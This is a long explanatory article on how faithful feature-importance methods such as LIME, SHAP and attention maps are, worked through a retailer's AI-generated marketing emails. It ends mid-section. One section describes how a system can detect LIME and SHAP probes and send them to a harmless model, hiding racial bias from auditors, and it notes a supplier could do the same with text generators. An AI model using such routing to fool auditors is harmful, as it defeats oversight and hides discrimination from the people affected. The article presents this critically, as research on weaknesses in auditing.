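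Photographs contain a lot of repetition. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained classifier still recognised about 64% of test images, compared with 77% for intact ones. Gradient-based scores did no better than random rankings in this test, as Neely and colleagues note. Two variants that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did better.

These results don't show that the gradient scores were wrong about the original classifier, because a retrained model can use information that the first one ignored. If the retailer's model relied only on the shoes in the brief, a new model trained without that phrase could learn to identify the shoes from the order history, and its accuracy might not fall. Remove and Retrain therefore measures whether the task requires the highest-ranked features, not whether the original model used them.

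Retraining is also impractical for most users. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanation methods without access to the underlying model. Even with access, a retailer couldn't afford to retrain a large generator for every method it wants to compare.

### Scrambled parameters and planted features

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a less demanding test. If importance scores explain what a model has learned, they should change when random numbers replace its learned parameters. The researchers made this replacement in image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat maps. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant known for its sharp images, gave nearly the same map until the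 random numbers reached the lowest layers. Its maps mostly traced edges in the photograph, which look convincing whatever the classifier has learned.

In the case of Ana's email, a method would fail this test if it highlighted names and numbers in every brief, whichever model wrote the line. Such a failure is serious, but passing proves little, because scores drawn at random would also change and so would pass. Comparing the scores can also mislead, because methods that multiply the gradient by the input still show the outline of the object when the gradients are noise.

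Planting a feature comes closest to giving testers a known correct answer. The retailer could fine-tune an open model to begin with "Hurry" whenever the brief contains a certain product code, then check whether a method gives that code the highest score. Neely and colleagues cite two studies with known answers. In one, LIME and SHAP tended to give the highest score to a word that had contributed nothing. In the other, a version of SHAP for decision trees became less accurate as the datasets grew more complex. But ContextCite nearly always found the malicious instructions its developers had hidden in texts.

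An artificial rule usually has one strong cause, so an importance method that succeeds on it may not succeed on a subject line whose tone comes from many weak influences. The model can also learn a different rule from the intended one. One of Pandey's classifiers, for example, learned to recognise a label from the background. Before using the planted code to test importance scores, the retailer should check that "Hurry" appears when the code is added and disappears when it is removed.

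### How much methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods and hope they agree, because there is no reliable set of correct scores to check against. Neely and colleagues applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP to BiLSTM and DistilBERT classifiers, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. They excluded comparisons between a method and the SHAP variant derived from it. The remaining pairs had an average Kendall's τ of 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. For sentences from film reviews, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 on the BiLSTM to 0.05 on DistilBERT. DistilBERT is a transformer, so it is closer to today's generative models than the BiLSTM is, but both classifiers only choose a label.

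Krishna and colleagues first asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement. Most look at the five to ten highest-ranked features and care about which ones appear, in what order, and whether each counts for or against the result. Almost all of them ignore differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. From these answers, the researchers derived six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

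$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

If one method's top three features are "running shoes", "34" and "20% off", in that order, and another's are "running shoes", "20% off" and "Ana", their feature agreement is two-thirds because they share two of the three. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only features in the same position. Only "running shoes" matches here, so rank agreement is one-third.

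One study compared six methods on four datasets. For a recurrent network that sorts news by topic, it looked at the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, but two random orders of 44 words would match at only about 2% of positions, so this is less dramatic than it sounds. Feature agreement between plain gradients and gradient-times-input reached 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random lists.

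Chance matters even more in their data from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The network had only seven features, and the researchers compared each method's top five. Two random lists of five from those seven would share 71% of their features on average. But a strict measure can't explain all of the disagreement. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in opposite directions for several defendants.

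On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method was 0.001. Larger features may produce more stable rankings, which would be a reason to score phrases instead of tokens, but the two comparisons also used different methods.

The group then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and gradient-times-input in 7% of its pairs. In about a third of answers, they cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third, their own intuition about the features. A test of faithfulness should not rely on such intuition, because it favors explanations that seem plausible.

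The paper's best-known figure is that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve such conflicts. It seems to come from only 14 people who had met the problem in their work. Seven had personal rules, five had no solution, and two said they would try to measure faithfulness.

### Error or a different question

Leave-one-out gave "20% off" a score of 1.8 and its Shapley value was 1.4, yet both were correct. Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so different rankings can be equally faithful. If two words in a text contradict each other, for instance, it makes little sense to ask which matters more for detecting the contradiction. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because each follows from different mathematical assumptions.

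That defence doesn't cover the two approximations of SHAP in Neely's experiment, which had an average τ of only 0.28 with each other. If both estimate the same Shapley values from the same baseline, at least one must be inaccurate, unless most of the mismatch comes from words with scores near zero, whose order hardly matters. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable.

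An analyst can often tell the cases apart by turning each score into a prediction. A leave-one-out score of 1.8 for "20% off" means that deleting the phrase should lower the target score by 1.8, and running the model without it can show that this is false. A Shapley value doesn't specify the effect of a single deletion, so this test can't show that it is wrong.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of a model's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. Users of such a model would see more consistent explanations, but could no longer treat that consistency as independent confirmation that the explanations are faithful.

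### Scores against direct intervention

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* shows how methods can agree and still miss the measured effects. It examines features inside GPT-2 Small instead of words in the input. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network, converts one of GPT-2's internal vectors into 32,768 numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable pattern.

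The experiment trained two small classifiers to judge from these numbers whether a sentence about a film was positive. SHAP and the gradient methods then scored how much each internal feature contributed to the classifiers' verdicts. For comparison, the researchers increased 116 of the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. A faithful score should predict the size of the shift (importance) and whether it favours "wonderful" or "awful" (direction). The table gives the rank correlations:

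| Classifier | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | Gradient-times-input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores were weakly related to the size of the effects and had no detectable relationship with their direction. The linear classifier's weights were related to direction but not detectably to size. Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Yet on the small neural network, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. An analyst who took that agreement as confirmation would have been overconfident.

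The same paper also tests the scores on planted changes. When the researchers added a clause with a clear opinion to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed internal features fairly well, at 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the one opinion word from a sentence, the result was 0.52 at best, although GPT-2's preference had moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect. If so, a low score is poor evidence that a feature doesn't matter.

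These correlations come from one layer of a small model from 2019, and smaller random samples of features gave no reliable correlations. In addition, the scores explain the classifiers, whereas the effects come from GPT-2 itself. Some of the mismatch may therefore arise because the classifiers use the internal features differently from GPT-2. If so, SHAP might still be faithful to the classifiers.

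### What a complete score cannot reveal

Better approximations would not remove every failure. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024; preprint 2022) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that certain scores can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, meaning that if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sum of their scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that inputs can vary continuously and that the model may be any function from a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

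A small construction shows why. Suppose the marketer wants to know whether raising Ana's discount from 20% to 25% would make "Hurry" more likely. Two possible models give "Hurry" these target scores:

| Discount | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% (Ana's brief) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

If only the discount differs from the baseline, completeness requires its importance score to be 2.0 in both models, because both outputs rise from 0 to 2.0. But a larger discount makes "Hurry" more likely in model A and less likely in model B. Any rule for reading the score, such as "a positive score means more of this will help", is therefore right for one model and wrong for the other. Linearity extends the problem to many features, because in a model that adds up a separate part for each feature, every part can vary in this way without affecting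 the other features' scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the marketer's question as a test. Its sensitivity is how reliably it recognises one kind of model, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises the other, each in the worst case. For any test that uses only the scores:

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already reaches 1. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient would distinguish the two models at 20%, where the slopes are 0.1 and −0.2 per percentage point. But it describes only small changes, so it couldn't show that "Hurry" peaks at 15% in model B.

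Shapley values for words have a similar limitation, even though words are either present or absent and don't vary continuously like a discount. In the earlier "Hurry" example, the target score was 1.0 with "20% off" alone, 0.2 with "until Sunday" alone and 2.0 with both. Suppose another model gives 1.8, 1.0 and 2.0 for the same three inputs. The Shapley values are 1.4 for "20% off" and 0.6 for "until Sunday" in both models, but deleting "until Sunday" when both phrases are present lowers the target score by 1.0 in the first model and by only 0.2 in the second.

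The theorem is a worst-case result, and the paper didn't test language models, so it doesn't show that trained generators often behave like model B, or that scores are uninformative about the models people use. Its practical lesson is that users should define what they want to know, because they can then often test the model directly. One run with a 25% discount in the brief answers the marketer's question for either model. Direct tests work best for narrow questions, because testing every possible change to a long brief would take too many runs.

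*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that when features are strongly linked, no importance ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" seems to mean that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose nearly all customers in their thirties buy running shoes. Two training runs could produce equally accurate models, one that relies on age and one that relies on purchases. A faithful ranking would put age first for one model and purchases first for the other, so it wouldn't be stable. An analyst could keep the ranking stable by declaring linked features tied. To answer Ana's complaint, the retailer only needs to explain the model that wrote her email, but that explanation may not hold after the supplier updates the model.

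### Classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP

Some failures are deliberate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the unnatural inputs that both methods create. Their system has three parts:

1. A biased classifier that decides by race alone, for example.
2. A harmless classifier that decides by an irrelevant feature.
3. A detector that has learned to distinguish real people's data from the artificial combinations that LIME and SHAP generate.

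The detector sends real people's data to the biased classifier, but it sends most of the altered profiles that LIME and SHAP create to the harmless one. The explanation then describes mainly the harmless classifier, so race can disappear from the important features even though it determines every real decision. In experiments on COMPAS and other tables of data about people, the explanations looked innocuous despite the extreme bias. Krishna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the two methods are vulnerable to "fair washing".

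A dishonest supplier of a text generator could try something similar, though Slack and colleagues didn't test text generators. Software in front of the model could detect briefs with missing words or rows of placeholders and send them to a version that ignores age. It would be much harder to detect a fluent brief that changes only Ana's age, from 34 to 70, because it looks like any other customer's. Natural replacements therefore protect against deception as well as accidental damage.

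Someone has to build the attack, so it doesn't show how often LIME or SHAP give misleading explanations of ordinary models. A person with a stake in the result may not need the attack if several methods conflict and one already gives the chart they want.

### Models trained for removal

Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, propose changing the model instead of the explanation method. They call a score faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the score predict the effect of a change to the input within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

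$$|\text{observed effect}-\text{predicted effect}|\le\xi$$

Testing importance scores by changing the input is valid only if the model was trained on inputs with that kind of change. Ordinary generators don't meet this condition when the test deletes words or inserts placeholders.

Their model, Steerling-8B, is the diffusion language model that learned by filling in masked tokens. Its training masked anything from none to all of a text, so even a brief with only a few words left resembles its training data. This matters for Shapley values, because calculating them involves running the model on such inputs. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. These figures come from the developer, but they suggest that the approach doesn't require an unusually large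 amount of computation. Madsen and colleagues also mention earlier work that added masking when fine-tuning an existing model, which would take less computation than training a new one.

Scores can be wrong even when the inputs are familiar. Steerling's input scores are leave-one-out scores computed with a mask, so they can still misjudge the effect of removing several phrases together. In the "Hurry" example, the sum of the two scores was 0.8 too high, so an analyst with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept each score on its own but reject their sum. The tolerance gives a precise meaning to Jacovi and Goldberg's "faithful enough", but someone still has to choose it.

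Such a model has also learned to treat a mask as text that exists but is hidden, and to guess that text from the context. If "20% off" is masked and the brief still says "until Sunday", the model may infer that there is a discount. Masking therefore shows what the model would write if the discount were hidden, while the marketer may want to know what it would write if there were no discount. She has to write a brief for a full-price email to find that out.

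### Choosing what to check

The most defensible use of importance scores is to decide what to test. Suppose the retailer wants to know which of 50 phrases in a long brief make its subject lines pushy. Testing every phrase would mean generating 51,000 lines, 1,000 with the original brief and 1,000 with each phrase replaced in turn. If the scores narrow the list to five phrases, 6,000 lines are enough. The retailer can then measure how often a line contains "Hurry" with and without each phrase, using replacements that leave the brief readable. If a score wrongly flags a phrase, the retailer runs one unnecessary test, but the conclusion still rests on the lines the model wrote.

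Scores can also reveal faults that nobody thought of, as when LIME showed that the classifier relied on "Posting" in message headers. A developer can confirm such a finding by changing the suspicious word. The tests give much less support for reporting a score as a share of the effect, or for concluding from a low score that a phrase had no influence. Duplicated information and deliberate manipulation can both hide a feature that matters, and the GPT-2 experiment suggests that scores are worse at detecting what a deletion changed. If Ana asks about her age, the firm should change it in the brief and measure the result, even if every chart scores "34" at zero.

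## How the tools are used in marketing

The retailer's campaign probably involves several models. One predicts which customers are likely to respond and selects Ana for the offer, and another writes her subject line. If the email contains a banner, a third may predict how many people will click on it. Importance scores for one of these models don't explain what the others produce.

If the scores for the response model rank age first, that is not evidence that the writing model used "34". The ranking still matters to Ana's complaint, because her age may have put her on the list for running shoes before anyone wrote the brief. A chart for the writing model could then correctly give age a score of zero, even though Ana would not have received the email if she had been 70. The firm therefore has to list its models and what each one is used to decide before it chooses a tool to explain any of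 them.

### Credit for a sale

Marketers also use Shapley values for channel attribution, which divides the credit for a sale among the ads a customer saw. Mohammadi cites work on this by Berman (2018) and by Singal and colleagues (2022). Suppose 1% of customers buy the shoes without seeing an ad, 2% after seeing only a search ad, 3% after only an email, and 6% after both. The search ad adds 1 percentage point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2 points. The email adds 2 or 4 points, so its value is 3.

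The arithmetic is the same as for "Hurry", but the evidence is different. The marketer can delete "20% off" and run the model again to see what it does without the phrase, but she can't rerun Ana's week without the search ad. She has to compare customers who saw the ad with customers who didn't, and people who see search ads for shoes were already searching for shoes, so the ad would get credit for their existing interest. Withholding the ad from randomly chosen customers avoids this problem, whichever formula divides the credit afterwards.

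Some channel-attribution models also use attention. *Can Large Language Models Identify Meaningful Touchpoints in Conversion Attribution?* (2026) cites two, including CAMTA ("Causal Attention Model for Multi-touch Attribution"). In such a model, a large weight on the email would describe how the model combined the advertisements to predict a sale. The weight alone wouldn't show that the email caused the sale, and it would be unrelated to the words of Ana's brief.

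### What simulated customers respond to

Some market researchers use language models to answer surveys in place of customers. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2026), whom Mohammadi cites, found that the models' estimates of what people would pay sometimes resembled those from human studies, but were often inaccurate and in some cases had the wrong sign. Peng and colleagues (2026) ran 19 studies of "digital twins", models that are each given one person's answers to hundreds of questions. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented.

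Mohammadi asks a more basic question about which parts of the prompt affect the model's answer. If the answer depends on the prompt's layout, it could match real customers' choices by luck. The 2026 version of the audit tests four open models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 27B, and Google's Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B. The models choose between two flights, two hotels or two smartphones, with 16 questions per category. Each option has a price and one other attribute.

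In the main example, Flight A costs \$200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs \$350 and takes two. The model must answer "A" or "B". Mohammadi reads the probability of each letter directly, so no random variation between answers comes in, and uses the log-odds as the target score:

$$f=\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}$$

The score is zero when both answers are equally likely and positive when the model favours "A".

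Mohammadi first changed details that should be irrelevant. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making that its more likely answer. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.500. For Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the probability from 0.915 to 0.593. These two cases were chosen as illustrations, but extra line breaks changed the score on all 16 flight questions for three of the four models. Asking the same question a thousand times wouldn't reveal this, because the probabilities change only when the text does.

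The smallest changes need some caution. The published effects of single edits on Muse Glimmer's score are all multiples of about 0.125 in log-odds, probably because the model calculates with rounded numbers. Near even odds, one such step changes the probability by about three percentage points, so the move from 0.438 to 0.531 is three steps. Gemma's drop of 2.0 in log-odds is much larger and unlikely to be due to rounding.

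### Wording against price

Mohammadi uses the "edit game" to compare such effects with the effect of a change that ought to matter. The game's players, the things that share the credit, are ten edits to the flight question and a \$150 change in the price of Flight A. Four edits change words, such as "Flight" to "Option", and six change only the formatting, such as a comma to a semicolon. Every combination is a complete question that a researcher could have written, so the test avoids damaged text. Eleven players give 2,048 combinations, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values.

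For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the flight questions.

These totals ignore plus and minus signs, so edits that cancel each other still count in full. In the main example, the ten edits' Shapley values for Muse Glimmer add up to 1.16 without signs and 0.50 with them. Applying all ten edits therefore raises the score from −0.25 to about 0.25 and the probability of the cheaper flight from 0.44 to about 0.56. This makes the cheaper flight the more likely answer, but the effect is much smaller than that of the price increase, which lowers the score by 3.25 in the original wording.

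The wording also changed how much the price affected the model's score. With all ten edits in place, the same \$150 lowered the score by only 2.50. A retailer using simulated customers to estimate price sensitivity could get a result about a quarter lower by wording the question differently.

Shapley values are averages, so they can hide how much an edit's effect depends on the other edits made. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's score by 0.38 when it was the only edit, and lowered it by 0.38 when it was the last of the ten edits. Its Shapley value was −0.08, which makes the edit look as if it hardly matters.

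### How much credit the product gets

The "word game" divides up a single question. Its players are the 49 pieces of the flight question: the two prices and two travel times with their units, all the other words, some punctuation and the line breaks. An underscore replaces each missing word, and the software estimates the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. With $\phi_i$ for the Shapley value of piece $i$, the attribute share is the part of the credit that goes to prices and travel times:

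$$\text{attribute share}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attributes}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{all pieces}}|\phi_i|}$$

The median share across the 16 flight questions ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. In the main example, Muse Glimmer's highest-valued piece was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with a single letter. Across all 16 questions, that instruction received a median of 40.1% of this model's credit.

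Other results in the audit show that the models do react to the price. In ten of the 16 flight questions, one flight is better on at least one attribute and no worse on the other. Every model chose the better flight in all ten, with a probability above 0.9.

The attributes' shares are low partly because the word game compares the real question with a page of underscores, and without the instruction the model has little reason to answer "A" or "B" at all. The attributes are also only four of the 49 pieces, so they would get just 8.2% of the credit if it were divided equally. The edit game is the better guide for a marketer who wants to know whether simulated customers care about price, because it measures what happens when the price changes.

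The share also depends on how the analyst divides the question into players. Mohammadi tried three ways with Qwen on the flight questions:

| Players | Number | Median attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece separately | 49 | 19.1% |
| Groups of words, such as "costs \$200" | 10 | 40.8% |
| The four attribute values, and everything else as one player | 5 | 64.7% |

In the middle row, the prices and travel times are also credited with the effects of the words around them. In the last row, cancellation between positive and negative values plays a large part. Suppose the attribute values have a combined size of 0.3, and two other words have Shapley values of 0.5 and −0.4. Scored separately, those two words have a combined size of 0.9, so the attributes get 0.3 out of 1.2, or 25%. If the analyst pools the two words and their effects simply add up, their combined size is only 0.1, and the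 attribute share rises to 75%, even though the model is the same.

Other choices mattered less. Replacing the underscore with nothing or with random tokens, or measuring probabilities instead of log-odds, left the median between 16.4% and 24.6%. Still, a market-research claim that simulated customers base "65% of their decision" on the product would mean very little without the list of players.

### Testing a phrase on simulated customers

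Marketers might also use simulated customers to test their copy, for instance to see whether "only \$200" makes a price look smaller. In the original question, adding "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, exactly as much as the four invisible characters did. Mohammadi repeated the test in all 1,024 versions of the question that the ten edits can produce. "Only" lowered the probability in 429 versions, raised it in 347 and made no difference in 248, and its average effect was practically zero. For both Gemma models, the word lowered the probability in nearly every version, the opposite of its intended effect.

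The 1,024 versions all combine the same ten edits, so they aren't a random sample of how marketers write, and some of the changes may be single rounding steps. But they show that a successful test with one wording proves little. Mohammadi calls picking the wording that gives the desired result, knowingly or not, prompt hacking. The suggested remedy is to write down the planned versions before the model answers any of them.

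Simulated customers often come with a persona, a description of the person the model should imitate. A persona's share of the credit can badly understate its influence. The sentence "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562 but received only 1% of the credit. A persona describing a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices raised the probability to almost 1 and received 12.6%. Much of a persona's effect seems to come from changing how the model responds to the flights, since the flight attributes' share rose from 21.2% without a persona to 45.8% with the budget-conscious one. A retailer who simulates customers of different ages should therefore compare the answers with and without the age rather than rely on the age's share.

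Mohammadi doesn't claim that the audit explains the models' internal workings, or that it is an error to give the instruction credit. The audit also can't show whether simulated choices match those of real customers. The evidence comes from short questions with one-letter answers, and the models had little or no chance to reason before answering. A model that reasons first may depend on the layout less, or differently.

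Another limit is the number of model runs needed. For a single question, testing one edit takes two runs, the edit game takes 2,048 and the word game takes 50,000. If a commercial model doesn't report the probabilities, the retailer has to estimate each one from many sampled answers. To compare "20% off" with free delivery, it makes sense to start by testing one edit and see whether the preference holds under a few rewordings.

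### Attention maps in advertising tools

At least two published advertising systems present attention as insight into why an advertisement works. *Against Opacity* (Yang, Ongpin and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts, before the advertiser spends any money, whether an advertisement's click-through rate (the share of viewers who click on it) will be below average, average or above average. Separate networks process the image, the text and a table of campaign data, and a final layer combines their results to make the prediction. The image network is a transformer, and heat maps show its attention weights.

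In one example, the attention map highlights a monitor and a game controller on a broadband provider's banner, for which the model predicts many clicks. In another, it highlights a woman in the background of a banner with a poor prediction, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this part hurt the banner's performance. That conclusion doesn't follow from the map, because attention weights are never negative and so don't show whether a part raised or lowered the prediction. The woman may have been the best part of the banner, and the poor prediction may have been due to the text, which the image map doesn't cover.

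Yang and colleagues evaluated the predictions, which reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for an earlier version of the model. They also showed 12 marketing professionals a language model's analysis of four companies' campaigns, and all 12 responded very positively. But the paper reports no test of whether the heat maps are faithful, and neither result shows that they are. The F1 score measures only how accurate the predictions are, and Pandey's classifiers were always right even when their attention was on the wrong part of the input.

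*MindFuse* (Farseev, Ongpin and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar click predictor with a language model that writes campaign stories. The heat maps come from the click predictor, so they can't explain why the language model wrote a particular story, although the paper's subtitle begins "Towards GenAI Explainability".

Farseev and colleagues tested the attention maps with live advertisements on Meta's platform. They removed or replaced highlighted elements and compared click rates across 65,107 impressions. Removing the main visual lowered the click rate by 58%, removing the button that invites people to click lowered it by 22%, and replacing the transparent background lowered it by 64%. They take this as confirmation that attention maps identify the elements that matter.

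The test measures how people react to the altered advertisements. A test of faithfulness would instead give the altered images to the predictor and check whether its prediction fell. The paper also doesn't describe a comparison in which the researchers removed parts that the map had not highlighted. This matters because an advertisement without its main picture will probably get fewer clicks whatever the map shows. The experiment produced 2,243 clicks across all versions, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact percentages are also uncertain.

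A marketer may not care about faithfulness if the highlighted elements attract clicks. But that makes the missing comparison even more important, because it would show whether the map is better than a designer's guess. Four of the paper's six authors work at SoMin.ai, a marketing-platform company, which is another reason to want an independent test.

### Written critiques

*Creative4U* (2025) uses written comparisons instead of heat maps. It trains a model that processes both images and text, using 7,088 pairs of advertising images. For each pair, the model describes how the two images differ, for example in background, layout or text, and predicts which one shoppers are more likely to click.

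On the test pairs, the model picked the same image as human annotators 79% of the time. It correctly described 80% of the differences they had marked, but only 40% of the points it raised matched theirs, so a model can evidently choose well while giving poor reasons. When the developers rewarded it only for correct choices in the right format, it still chose correctly in 75% of cases, but only 20% of its points matched. For another version, 70% of its points matched and 77% of its choices were correct, but it covered fewer of the marked differences. The developers preferred the version that chose best, so its users get less accurate reasons than they could have.

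All these figures compare the critiques with human judgement, so they measure plausibility. The critiques still seem useful. The developers' image team used them over several rounds to improve the backgrounds and text of AI-generated images. The rate at which these images beat human-made ones rose from 12.2% to 44.5%. The paper describes no comparison group that revised its images without the critiques, so part of the gain may come from repeated attempts. But the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can help people without reflecting how the model works.

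The developers also ran month-long live tests on Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. With no further ranking, the images that *Creative4U* selected had a click-through rate 7.1% higher than randomly selected ones, while an established selection method achieved a 4.7% increase. This is good evidence that *Creative4U* selects effective images, but the tests did not evaluate its critiques.

### Live tests without an explanation

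*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding a good advertisement without using explanations. Working with Meta, the researchers had a language model rewrite human-written advertisements. A predictor trained on earlier live tests ranked the new versions, and the language model used the ranking to write better ones. The main experiment compared 10 human-written and 40 AI-refined versions in a live test that gradually sent more viewers to the versions most likely to be best.

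The best AI-refined version got 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one. In two further experiments, the gains were 46.7% and 36.2%. The main experiment had four times as many AI-refined versions as human-written ones, so the best AI-refined version was more likely to win even if the versions were no better on average. The gap therefore doesn't show how much better a typical AI-refined version was.

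The advertisement that the predictor scored highest finished 43rd out of 50 in the test. A perfectly faithful chart would have explained why the predictor gave such a poor advertisement its highest score. Lee and colleagues therefore used the predictor only to help decide what to test. Its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human-written one, whereas a random 30 would include between three and four on average.

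A live test of this kind can show which advertisement works but not why, because the winner may differ from the others in its opening, length and offer all at once. To find out whether "until Sunday" helped, the retailer has to test two versions that differ only in that phrase. Importance scores for the predictor might suggest which phrase to test first, although a predictor that can be this wrong about whole advertisements may also be wrong about their parts.

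### Credit for sources in AI search

The retailer may also want to know whether its web page contributed to an answer from an AI search engine, which writes a reply from several pages instead of only listing links. Publishers have a financial interest in the same question, because people who read the reply may never visit the pages behind it. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, propose a way to divide credit, and eventually money, among the sources:

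1. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and gives each a weight.
2. It scores how well each source supports each key point.
3. A formula defines what any set of sources is worth. It takes the set's best support score for each key point, multiplies it by the key point's weight and adds up the results.
4. For each key point, software sorts the sources by support score and works out their exact Shapley values under this formula, without going through all the possible sets. The weighted sum of these values is each source's credit.

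With $v_{ij}$ for the support that source $i$ gives key point $j$, and $w_j$ for the key point's weight, the value of a set of sources $I$ is:

$$U(I)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in I}v_{ij}$$

Suppose the only key point, with a weight of 1, is that the shoes cost \$100. The retailer's page supports it with a score of 0.9, a review with 0.6 and a forum post with 0.3. All three sources cover the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The retailer and the review share the next 0.3, so each gets 0.15, and the retailer alone gets the last 0.3. The credit is 0.55 for the retailer, 0.25 for the review and 0.10 for the forum post, which adds up to 0.9. Leave-one-out would give the retailer 0.3 and the other two nothing.

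This simple structure lets the method calculate exact Shapley values with little compute, because it doesn't have to rerun the search model with sources removed. On a dataset of questions that require several sources, its results had an overlap of 0.88 with the sources people had marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match. The method used 5.4% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed.

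The drawback of this saving is that Patel and colleagues measure how well a page supports the finished answer, and a page can support an answer that came from somewhere else. If the search model had learned the price in training, the retailer's page would still get 0.55. ContextCite is better for finding what caused a statement, but it needs the search model's log-probabilities. Support may be a reasonable basis for paying publishers, but it doesn't show the retailer whether changing its page would change the answer.

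### What shopping agents respond to

A customer can also leave the choice to a shopping agent, a program that uses a language model to compare and buy products. Mohammadi cites experiments by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2026) that changed one detail at a time in what such agents read. The agents' choices shifted with a product's position, a sponsored tag and small changes to the product's description.

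These experiments measure influence directly, without an importance score. Suppose an agent buys the retailer's shoes in 30 of 100 runs when they are listed first, and in 15 of 100 when they are listed fifth on an otherwise identical page. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so position probably affects what this agent buys. A different agent, or the next version of the same one, might behave differently.

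Changing one detail at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of details. A sponsored tag might help a product listed fifth but make no difference to one listed first. A retailer needs eight versions of the page to test every combination of two positions, two descriptions, and the tag being present or absent.

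## What the tools contribute to accountability

A firm is accountable for an email if it has to answer to someone who can check the answer and act on it. Ana can ask the retailer whether her age shaped the subject line, but she can't see its models or data, so she may need a data protection authority or a court to check the reply. The reply can include an importance chart, but the chart alone doesn't make the retailer accountable, because the retailer produced it and Ana can't verify it.

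Customers and regulators can ask four questions about a marketing message. The tools help with each of them, but the firm also needs evidence of another kind:

| Question | What a score or heat map can show | What the firm needs as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this person get this message? | Which attributes the selection model relied on, and which parts of the brief affected the wording | The selection rule, the person's data at the time and the purpose of the campaign |
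| Did a sensitive trait affect it? | Whether the trait deserves a closer look | Results for the same person with only the trait changed |
| What supports the claim in the copy? | Which part of the input the model took the claim from | Proof that the claim is true |
| Did payment shape a recommendation? | Which pages in the model's input influenced the answer | Recommendations with and without the payment |

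Suppose the retailer emails every customer whose predicted chance of buying is above 10%. The average customer's chance is 4% and Ana's is 12%. SHAP scores might attribute 5 of the 8 extra points to her age and 3 to her running shoes. To explain why she got the email, the firm must also tell her about the 10% cut-off, which a person chose, and about the campaign's aim of selling running shoes. The scores also don't show whether she would have been above the cut-off at another age.

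### Changing only the age

The direct way to find out whether age affected the wording is to change it and generate the line again, many times:

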